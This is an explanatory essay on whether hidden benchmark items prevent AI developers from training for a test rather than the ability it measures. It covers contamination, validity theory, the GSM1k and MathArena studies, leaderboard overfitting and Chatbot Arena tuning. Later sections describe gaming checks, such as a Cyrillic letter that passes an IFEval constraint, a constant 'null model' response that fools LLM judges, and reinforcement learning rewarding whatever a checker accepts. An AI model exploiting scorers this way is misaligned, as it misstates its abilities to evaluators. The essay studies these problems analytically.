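# Do hidden test items stop AI developers from optimizing for the test instead of the ability it measures?

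## What does hiding a test's items hide, and what does it leave visible?

An AI benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. It consists of questions or tasks, called items, along with an answer key and a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. Many benchmarks are public, so anyone can download them. Examples include GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

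Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, so a public test's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and the term also covers close copies of items. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite one case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

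Many test makers use hidden tests, whose items developers cannot see before the tester scores their model. But developers can usually still find out what kind of item to expect, then write thousands of similar ones and train on those. This is training on the test task, one form of what people in the field informally call "benchmaxxing". People disagree about what a high score on a hidden test means after such training. Critics suspect that the model has learned patterns specific to the test, while defenders answer that anyone gets better at math by practicing math problems.

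A construct is the ability or trait that a test's makers want to measure. A task distribution is the population of possible items that a test draws on, with its typical style, format, topics and difficulty. Suppose a tester wants to measure mathematical reasoning and writes 400 short word problems about shopping, wages and train journeys, each with a whole-number answer. The construct is mathematical reasoning, and the task distribution is every problem of the same kind that the tester might have written. The task distribution is much narrower than the construct, which also includes proof, estimation and finding the mistake in someone else's argument. A test's coverage is how much of the construct, and how many kinds of task, it samples, so this test has poor coverage.

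### Ways of keeping items unseen

A private test set is most secure when it never leaves the tester's own machines. In its Face Recognition Vendor Test, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs vendors' algorithms on images that no vendor has seen, and it often keeps the images secret after the evaluation ends. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants feedback from one set of items while they work and uses a second, hidden set to decide the final ranking.

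Testers can rarely do the same with the leading commercial language models, because the companies keep the models on their own servers and outsiders reach them through an interface (an API). Testers have to send the company the full text of every item each time they run the test. Unpublished items sent this way form a semi-private set, and they might leak because the company could store them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students remember only a few of the SAT's questions, and those imperfectly, while a server can record a whole test. Scale AI, which sells training data and also ranks models on unpublished items in its SEAL leaderboards, tries to limit the effect of leaks by blocking models that may already have seen the prompts.

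A tester can also use items written after a model's training has ended. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new items from its users, who type in their own questions and vote between two anonymous answers. A program can also generate new items for each model, for example by filling a template with different names and numbers.

All of these methods leave much of the test visible. Developers usually know the format, the scoring rule and the list of topics, and they often have sample items. Sometimes a short description is enough to guide training. Truong and colleagues describe SEAL's math problems as "GSM8K-style", and GSM8K includes thousands of worked examples that anyone can train on. When items are generated from a published template, the template reveals the entire task distribution, even though no one has seen the particular questions.

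Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content, which they would keep secret, and design, which they would publish. Content consists of the questions, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the formula that combines item scores into a total. Design consists of the construct, meaning the ability the test is supposed to measure, and the evidence that scores track it. They argue persuasively that unless the design is public, outsiders cannot check whether a supposed test of general intelligence mostly tests coding or factual recall. They cite the SAT as a precedent. Its owner, the College Board, keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

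The task distribution doesn't fit neatly into either hidden items or public design. Truong and colleagues count the SAT's specifications as design, and therefore as public, yet a detailed specification describes the task distribution, and test-preparation companies write practice exams from such documents. Under the proposal, individual questions would therefore stay hidden, but the pattern they follow would be public. Hiding the pattern too would recreate the problem that public design is meant to solve, because outsiders couldn't tell what the score measured.

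### From a score to an ability

A hidden test can accurately measure how often a model solves the kind of problem on the test. If the 400 hidden word problems are a random draw from the task distribution, and the developer has learned nothing about those particular items, then the share the model gets right is an unbiased estimate of its average over the whole distribution. A model that scores 88 percent would solve about 88 percent of all problems of this kind, with a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400), or about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate is sound however the developer trained the model, even if training included a million look-alike problems.

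The step from there to "this model is good at mathematical reasoning" is a separate inference. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, the measurement theorist Michael Kane (1990) proposed that testers treat the interpretation of a score as an argument from the score to a conclusion about the test taker, with support for each inference and assumption. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer that uses Kane's framework, describes the inferences. Scoring is the inference that a mark captures what the test taker did. Generalization goes from the items on the test to performance across the test domain, and evidence such as the sampling plan and the number of items supports it. Extrapolation goes from the test setting to performance in real life, and needs other evidence, such as how authentic the test setting is.

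*Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, draws the boundary in the same place. Kane's "universe of generalisation" is the range of tasks that an assessment might reasonably have included, given its syllabus. People usually care about the broader domain beyond it.

For an AI benchmark, the universe of generalization is the distribution of tasks from which the items are drawn. Secrecy strengthens the generalization step, from scores on the items to performance across that distribution, because performance on a leaked item no longer indicates performance on the unleaked ones. It doesn't strengthen the extrapolation step, from performance across the distribution to the ability the test is meant to measure. Kane warned that testers without clear guidelines tend to choose evidence by convenience, and in the worst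 case treat one easy kind as a complete answer. Secrecy could easily be used this way, because a tester can state in one line that the items have never been public, while showing that word problems can stand in for mathematical reasoning takes a research program.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test developer Educational Testing Service, named two ways a test can mismeasure its construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as familiarity with a question format. Messick held that every test has both problems to some degree. Training on the test task can exploit both. The 400 word problems omit most of mathematics, so a developer can raise the score by improving the model only on the part they cover. Some of the improvement may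 come from cues, such as the fact that every number in a problem is needed to solve it. Hidden items have the same omissions and cues as public ones because they come from the same distribution.

### The two gaps

Suppose a model scores 92 on a public set of word problems, 88 on a hidden set from the same task distribution, and 70 on a changed form that tests mathematical reasoning through a different but equally difficult kind of task.

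public − changed form = (public − hidden) + (hidden − changed form)

92 − 70 = (92 − 88) + (88 − 70)

22 = 4 + 18

The 4-point drop from 92 to 88 is the memorization gap, the part of the public score that disappears on hidden items from the same task distribution. The further 18-point drop is the transfer gap, the part of the hidden score that disappears when the tester measures the same construct in another form. Hiding the items corrects for 4 of the 22 points. Someone who saw only the 92 and the 88 would probably conclude that the benchmark measured the construct well.

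The sum holds for any three numbers, so it doesn't by itself show that its terms measure memorization and failed transfer. With 400 items in each set, the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 2 points, which makes it barely distinguishable from noise, while the 18-point gap has a standard error of just under 3. The changed form also has to test the same construct. If it put the problems into diagrams, a model might fail because it reads diagrams badly.

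The assumption that the two forms are equally difficult is the one most likely to be wrong. Suppose models with no special preparation for either form average 80 on the word problems and 68 on the new tasks. Difficulty then accounts for 12 of the 18 points, which leaves only 6 for the transfer gap. If the new tasks were easier than the word problems, the comparison would understate the transfer gap and could hide it completely.

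A model with a large transfer gap may still have learned something real. Score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in the construct. Suppose an earlier version of the model scored 60 on both the hidden set and the changed form, and training on word problems then raised those scores to 88 and 70. If the changed form is a fair measure, 18 points of the 28-point rise on the hidden set are inflation. The other 10 carried over to a kind of task the developer had not trained for, and anyone who believes that practice builds ability can cite them as evidence.

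### Tasks that are new to the developer

François Chollet, the AI researcher whose argument led to the ARC-AGI tests, set a more demanding standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A system's skill at a task depends heavily on the knowledge its developers build in and the data they train it on. With unlimited amounts of either, developers can give the system as much skill at the task as they want, and its score then shows little about how it would handle something unfamiliar. Chollet therefore asked for developer-aware generalization, his term for success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before.

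Almost every chess game reaches positions that a chess program has never encountered, so the program constantly handles new situations. But its programmers knew it would play chess and built it for that. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI tests, concludes that when a system has extensive task-specific knowledge that a human lacks, its score measures the developer's cleverness in encoding that knowledge.

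Hidden items are new to both the system and its developer, but the kind of task is usually familiar to both. To meet Chollet's standard, a tester would have to use a kind of task that developers did not anticipate. One way is a construct shift, which changes how the test measures its construct so that preparation for the old form no longer helps by itself. The new items are then out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different task distribution than the available training examples.

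How much heavy preparation undermines a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. Chollet wanted to measure intelligence, which he defined by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and under that definition heavy preparation spoils the measurement. A hospital that buys software to read chest X-rays wants skill at that task. It has little reason to mind if the developer trained the software on ten million X-rays, provided that the hospital's patients resemble those in the test. Benchmarks of "reasoning" are harder to classify, because their names suggest an ability much broader than the items cover.

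*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) supports the stricter reading with a thought experiment in which one model has seen 3 GSM8K-style questions and another has seen 10,000. The paper argues that the first model may still need multi-step reasoning to solve its next question, while the second may need only pattern completion. One objection is that a student who has worked through 10,000 problems usually understands more than one who has done three. Final answers alone cannot show whether a given model has gained understanding or is only completing patterns.

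Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, stretch the word "contamination" to cover this case. They sort contamination into five types according to the precaution that each one defeats:

- Direct: the item itself is in the training data.
- Derivative: the training data contain the source behind the item, such as the published case reports from which someone built a private medical test.
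- Temporal: the model has learned how an event turned out, so a question that looks like a forecast becomes one of recall.
- Distributional: the items are new, but their pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: the model finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

They say that hiding items blocks only the direct type. They also had two outside coders check 41 documents, about half of them releases from seven organizations and the rest evaluation papers, and no document addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed (median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the audit is better evidence of a general lack of coverage than of any exact rate.

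Angulo and colleagues propose a check for distributional contamination. Before scoring, the tester fixes a set of changes that should not affect the construct, such as new names, different numbers or an added irrelevant clause. The tester then reports scores on the original and altered items, with intervals. A drop beyond chance is evidence of such contamination, though not proof. The check takes little effort, and it will catch a model that depends on surface details. It can easily miss a wider transfer gap, because the altered items are still word problems. A model trained on 10,000 word problems, with all sorts of names and numbers, could score 88 on both versions but only 70 on another kind of task.

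## How well does secrecy stop memorization?

Hiding a test's items keeps a model from memorizing them, and memorization alone can give a model with no mathematical ability a near-perfect score on a math test. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference, but scores jumped at around 100 copies and were near-perfect with the most copies. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the gains vanished. The largest model solved at most 0.04 percent of the altered problems, however many copies it had trained on.

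Models this small can't solve competition problems at all, so the experiment measures only recall. It doesn't show how much a given leak would inflate a frontier model's score. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

Theory also supports using fresh items. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers a tester who sees only a model's answers to items that the model may have trained on. Talwar proved that the tester can estimate the model's real performance only if a small number of distinct items make up nearly all of the task distribution. A transit agency's chatbot may meet that condition, because passengers keep asking what a monthly pass costs, and a memorized answer serves them well. Math word problems don't meet it, because people can always write new ones. To test a model on those, the tester needs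 fresh items or some further way to probe the model.

### A hidden twin of GSM8K

The best-known measurement of a memorization gap in language models is from 2024, so its results for particular models are out of date. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that closely imitate those in GSM8K.

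Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote new problems requiring that many steps. Other annotators solved every problem independently, and the team discarded those with conflicting answers. It then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because large numbers are harder for models.

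Several checks suggest GSM1k matched GSM8K well. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems picked out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five 21.83 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was perhaps slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both.

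Accuracy on the new GSM1k problems was up to 8 percent lower. Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The frontier models of the time, including the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models, scored about the same on both sets. So did Mistral Large, even though smaller Mistral models had scored lower on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral had removed test problems from the training data of only its largest model. They lean toward the view that a strong enough model learns elementary reasoning whether or not it has seen the test. Even the models that scored lower could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of them.

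Memorization explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned that text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on material similar to GSM8K, or chose the final version of a model by its GSM8K score.

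GSM1k's problems closely match GSM8k's, so a lower score on GSM1k is credible evidence of memorization. But because the problems are so similar, GSM1k can't show whether the models that did about as well on both tests had learned to reason about arithmetic in general or only to solve this type of problem. Training on look-alike problems would raise both scores.

### New problems from math contests

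Math competitions give testers a fresh supply of problems every year. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run models on contests within hours or days of the event. They also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME (a qualifying exam for the US math olympiad) and the less prominent HMMT. One year's exam may be harder than another's, so they used human results to put the two years on the same scale. A model that hadn't memorized the 2024 problems should place at roughly the same percentile of human entrants in both years.

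Many models beat this prediction by 10 to 20 points on the older AIME, whose answers had been online for longer. Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about 40 points. The discrepancy on the HMMT was much smaller, probably because training data contained fewer copies of its problems.

The old exam therefore overstated many models' ability, but strong models also did well on new problems. GPT-5 averaged 91 percent across four 2025 contests, and on the two with human data it beat the threshold for the top 1 percent of entrants. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after all four contests, so the model may have been trained on their problems. Better evidence comes from February 2025, when Balunovic and colleagues found that reasoning models' success on older contests carried over well to newly released ones.

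However, some new contest problems resemble ones already online. A web search found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems for 2025, though most of these were easy and made little difference to the results. The samples are also small. Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-5's average a margin of error of 2.4 points, but they treat four attempts at each of 130 problems as 520 independent answers. If a model's attempts at the same problem are usually all right or all wrong, the margin is closer to 5 points. The AIME also keeps its format from year to year, so a developer can train on decades of past papers. Like GSM1k, a new edition corrects for memorized answers but not for any transfer gap.

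### Years of tuning against the same items

Before large language models, researchers worried that a team could overfit to test items without training on them, by trying thousands of designs and keeping those that happened to do well on the test. Two studies from 2019 looked for this subtler kind of overfitting and found less than many people had feared.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.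 If later models had improved by tuning to the old pictures, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They had asked crowd workers which pictures showed a given object, and choosing pictures that more workers had picked could raise average accuracy by 14 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in how the team had matched the old and new pictures by how often workers picked them. After they corrected it, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A large gap between scores on an old test and its twin can therefore be mostly a difference in difficulty, which is why GSM1k's checks on human solving speed are important.

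Kaggle's contests avoid most of this problem, because the site usually splits a single pool of items at random between the public leaderboard and the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two sets in 120 contests. Some contests received up to 35,000 submissions, yet the effect of overfitting was typically below 1 percentage point even among the best entries. The exceptions mostly had tiny test sets or splits that weren't random. One had a public set of 90 items, and another had about 4,000 items that came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 items to protect against overfitting.

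*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Its examples are the contests with the widest gaps. They show that serious overfitting happens, but the 2019 survey is a better guide to how often, because it covered popular classification contests in general.

The two 2019 studies support the claim that people can reuse a large test many times without ruining it. They don't show that publishing a test's answers is harmless when testing a language model, which may have trained on them. In these studies, the image classifiers learned from a fixed training set that excluded the test pictures, and Kaggle withheld the answers to its test items.

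### How scores leak a hidden set

Small hidden tests are more vulnerable because each score reveals a little about the items. A developer who has seen none of the questions can exploit this by testing many versions of a model and announcing the best result, as companies have done with private variants on Chatbot Arena.

Suppose a developer tests 100 variants of a model on 400 hidden word problems, and each variant would solve 80 percent of all such problems. Each variant's score has a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The developer can therefore expect to announce 85 percent for a model that would solve 80 percent of new problems. Real variants share many of their mistakes, which usually makes the gain smaller.

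The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of variants tested. If a developer chooses k variants in advance and tests them all on n items, the largest error in their scores is on the order of √(log k / n). In the example, going from 100 variants to 10,000 raises the expected gain from 5 points to a little under 8. With 10,000 items instead of 400, the best of 100 variants would gain only 1 point.

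Errors can grow much faster when a contestant uses earlier scores to design later submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on contests that, like Kaggle's, hand out the questions and withhold the answers. The contestant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score above 50 percent. The contestant then takes a majority vote of these sets on each question, which adds up their small advantages over chance. The error now grows as √(k / n), without the logarithm.

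For a test of 400 yes-or-no questions, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can expect roughly these scores:

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 61% |
| 400 | 57% | 71% |
| 1,600 | 58% | 87% |

On any other questions, the same contestant would get 50 percent. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The contestant's leaderboard score improved steadily, while performance on the remaining 8,000 stayed at chance.

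An AI developer who never sees the questions can't choose an answer for each one, so the attack doesn't carry over directly to a fully hidden test. Developers can still use the scores, though less effectively, by adjusting a model's training after each score and retesting it.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the tester reveals. It compares each new entry's score with the contestant's previous best. If the new score is better by a set margin, the contestant sees it, rounded. Otherwise the contestant sees the old best again. Small lucky fluctuations therefore reveal almost nothing, and with a margin of 1 percentage point there can be at most about 100 improvements. Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test items, the leaderboard's error stays on the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the contestant follows. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from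 a real Kaggle contest, the Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's own. That contest had seen little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

The remedy has limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that, under the Ladder, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a weakness that lets contestants badly overfit the leaderboard when the test is small.

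Some prominent hidden tests are very small. By 2024, ARC Prize had returned about 10,000 scores from a private set of only 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and the organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. A tester can keep some items in reserve. Zhang and colleagues held back a small number of finished GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked when sent to companies' models.

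### Do private benchmarks last longer?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared 60 language model benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart and are near the highest level that any model has reached. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. The comparison is relevant to secrecy because private benchmarks might be expected to stay useful for longer if secrecy keeps scores meaningful. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) go further and say that private test sets give no protection once the characteristics of their task distribution become known.

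The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. About half of all 60 were saturated, so one would expect 2 of the 4 private benchmarks to be saturated if secrecy had no effect, and 1 if it halved the risk. No statistical method can reliably detect a difference of one benchmark among four. The study also didn't compare private tests whose task distribution was widely known with those whose distribution was not, so it can't show that familiarity with the distribution cancels the protection.

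The count of 29 also depends on how the researchers measured uncertainty. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical noise in the scores. The calculation uses √n instead of the number of items, n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top model scores 92 percent on a 400-item test and the fifth scores 87, the calculation uses 20 items, and the index is about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as highly saturated. With all 400 items, it falls below 0.01, which counts as very low. Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice across all 60 benchmarks. The ranking from least to most saturated stayed similar, but only 18 percent of benchmarks remained in the same category.

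Even a perfect measure of saturation would not show whether scores still reflect ability. If one company's model had memorized a public test and its rivals' models had not, it would score far above them. The benchmark would look unsaturated, but the top score would overstate the model's ability. A benchmark can also be saturated while its scores are valid because, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, models may simply have mastered the task. In 2024, the best models were bunched near the top of GSM8K, and they did about as well on GSM1k's hidden problems.

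## How can a developer train for a test nobody outside has seen?

Developers can prepare for a hidden test by using what they know about its method. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) treat this as a milder way of optimizing for a benchmark than training on its contents.

### Mass-producing look-alike tasks

Suppose a developer has 20 sample problems from the hidden test of word problems about shopping, wages and train journeys. It can turn them into training material as follows:

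1. A model writes 100,000 more problems in the same style.
2. The model attempts each problem several times and writes out its reasoning.
3. A checker, such as a short program that computes the answer, rejects the wrong attempts.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning in the attempts that passed.
5. The improved model writes and solves more problems, and the cycle repeats.

The ARC Prize team describes this loop in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced its third ARC-AGI test. The loop can produce millions of tasks, enough that a model hardly has to adapt to anything new on the test. The team believes this happened to the first two ARC-AGI tests, "either incidentally or intentionally", although the tasks behind the official scores were private.

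Generating many problems helps the developer cover patterns that the samples miss. Suppose the tester's problems follow 1,000 equally common patterns, and the developer's model produces all of them equally often. About 37 percent of the patterns would still be missing after 1,000 generated problems, and almost none after 10,000. Real models favor some patterns over others, so coverage would be less even, but the developer can easily generate more problems.

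This method requires a few sample questions or a good description of the test, and a reliable way to check answers. The developer doesn't need the hidden items, because they follow the same patterns as the samples. A search of the training data for leaked questions would find nothing, since none leaked. The method works less well for essays and other answers that a program can't check, or when the hidden tasks differ from the public samples.

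### Practice environments modeled on evaluations

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning. They put the model in an environment, which consists of a task, any tools it requires and an automatic check for success. The model tries many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior led it to pass. Suppose a hidden coding test requires models to fix bugs in real software. A developer can collect thousands of other programs, introduce bugs, and use each program's own tests to check the fixes. The developer only has to know the type of work, the tools and what counts as success.

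Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that, from what he hears, every company has teams that keep producing new training environments. These teams have to choose what to build, and they want good scores on release day, so they "take inspiration from the evals". Sutskever thinks they do this inadvertently, and that it could help explain why models do better on tests than in real use.

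Sutskever compared today's models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after practicing for 10,000 hours. Another student does very well after only 100 hours, and he expects that student to have the better career. But the second student learned much faster and was presumably more talented from the start. The comparison is a good reason not to infer talent from a heavily practiced skill, but it doesn't show that the practice failed to make the first student a better programmer.

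Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, was blunter in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December. Benchmarks almost always come with an automatic check, so they are easy to imitate as training environments. He wrote that teams in AI labs inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks, and that "Training on the test set is a new art form," though the technique he describes doesn't require the test set. Karpathy also credited reinforcement learning with automatic checks with real progress. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, he said it led models to break problems into intermediate steps and learn a range of problem-solving strategies.

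Testers can replace their items, but this is expensive. Nick Heiner works for Surge, which sells human evaluation and runs its own leaderboard. His *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026) estimates costs for a hypothetical coding benchmark of 1,000 tasks that each take an engineer 60 hours to create. Building it would cost $15 million, and replacing a third of the tasks would cost another $5 million every year. If the new tasks are of the same kind, the developer's practice environments remain just as useful.

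### Learning what the scoring rewards

A model can lose points because of how it writes an answer. In April 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that this raised Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the firm's overall index. The larger Llama 4 Maverick gained only one point. Scout had not changed, so Meta could presumably have gained about as much by training it to use the wording the firm already accepted.

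Such training can make a score more accurate. Heiner describes an office task whose checker accepted a phone number in only one format, which the instructions didn't specify. One strong model did the task correctly 80 percent of the time but scored 20 percent, because it often chose other formats. If it learned the required format, its score would rise to match what it could already do.

Models can also learn to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task. In another of Heiner's examples, an item from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, asked for a story with a limit on the letter I. The checker counted only the Latin letter, so a response passed by using a Cyrillic letter that looks identical. Reinforcement learning can produce such tricks without anyone planning them, because it strengthens whatever the checker accepts.

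The developer needs to know only the answer format and the scoring rule, which apply to every item, hidden or not. Their importance varies. When Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, tried different instructions and settings on the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, one OpenAI model's average ranged from 74 to 80 percent, which could be chance with so few questions. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that connects a model to its tools made a bigger difference, up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI warns that customizing this software for each model risks tuning it to the test.

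Some tests use a second language model to judge the answers, so the judge's weaknesses affect the scores. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same response to every instruction. The researchers wrote that response without access to the test's instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, the null model had a win rate of 86.5 percent after a correction for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

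Hiding the questions would have made no difference, because the response didn't depend on them. The experiment shows that a top score from these 2024 judges could reflect no ability. It doesn't show that any company cheated this way, and a person who read the answers would notice the trick immediately. However, the researchers warned that a cheater could use a language model to write less obvious versions.

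### Chatbot Arena's live questions

Chatbot Arena should be one of the hardest tests to prepare for, because its users write new prompts all the time. The site, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, turns their votes between pairs of answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Each AI model i has a strength π, and its chance of beating model j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena reports these strengths on a logarithmic scale, on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the votes.

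A developer can't know future prompts, but it can learn what users tend to ask and which answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on 2 million of these contests, or battles, involving 243 models. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

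Each battle sends the user's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model can record every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7 percent combined. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34 percent of battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3 percent on any day.

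Past prompts are a good guide to later ones. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January, or 9 percent counting close paraphrases. The other prompts were new, but they came from a distinctive group of users who lean toward software development. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix also changes over time, which favors companies with recent data. Prompts in Russian rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024.

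To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model with the same amount of training but different shares of examples from Arena battles. They then tested the copies on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
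|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Repeated prompts probably explain only a small part of the 26-point gain. If 9 percent of ArenaHard's prompts had close copies in the training data, and the model won on all of them, its win rate would have risen by about 7 points. The rest would have to come from learning the kinds of prompts Arena users write and the kinds of answers the judge rates highly.

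Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena, but the MMLU scores are weak evidence for that. MMLU mostly tests academic knowledge, which a short round of training on chats would be unlikely to add. The model might have become more helpful in conversation generally, and MMLU would not have detected it. Conversations with a different group of users would have been a better comparison.

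Arena objects that ArenaHard, unlike Chatbot Arena, uses fixed prompts and no human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's results correlate 98.6 percent with Arena's human rankings. But that correlation could break down once developers train for the test. The null model scored 83.0 on ArenaHard, although human voters would have rejected its answers. Arena's objection is therefore sound, and the experiment doesn't establish how much Arena data would raise a model's score with real voters.

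Developers can also use the prompts without training on them directly. Singh and colleagues note that a company could adjust the mix of its other training data to match what Arena users ask, or generate new examples from a small sample of prompts.

### Llama 4 and the voters' taste

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-documented case of tuning a model to Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the month before the release, plus 16 on its leaderboard for vision models. Meta then advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that this was not the model Meta released.

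The experimental version ranked second, while The Decoder reported that the released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it later that month. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In a statement that Willison reposted, Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defense that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental".

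Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. Even if true, his denial doesn't address the complaint about Arena, because a company can tune a model to voters' taste without any test items. It needs only examples of answers that voters preferred, or a chance to try different styles and compare the scores.

Arena has a statistical adjustment for this, called style control. It adds a term for presentation to the Bradley-Terry model:

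log-odds that i beats j = (β_i − β_j) + γ × (style of i − style of j)

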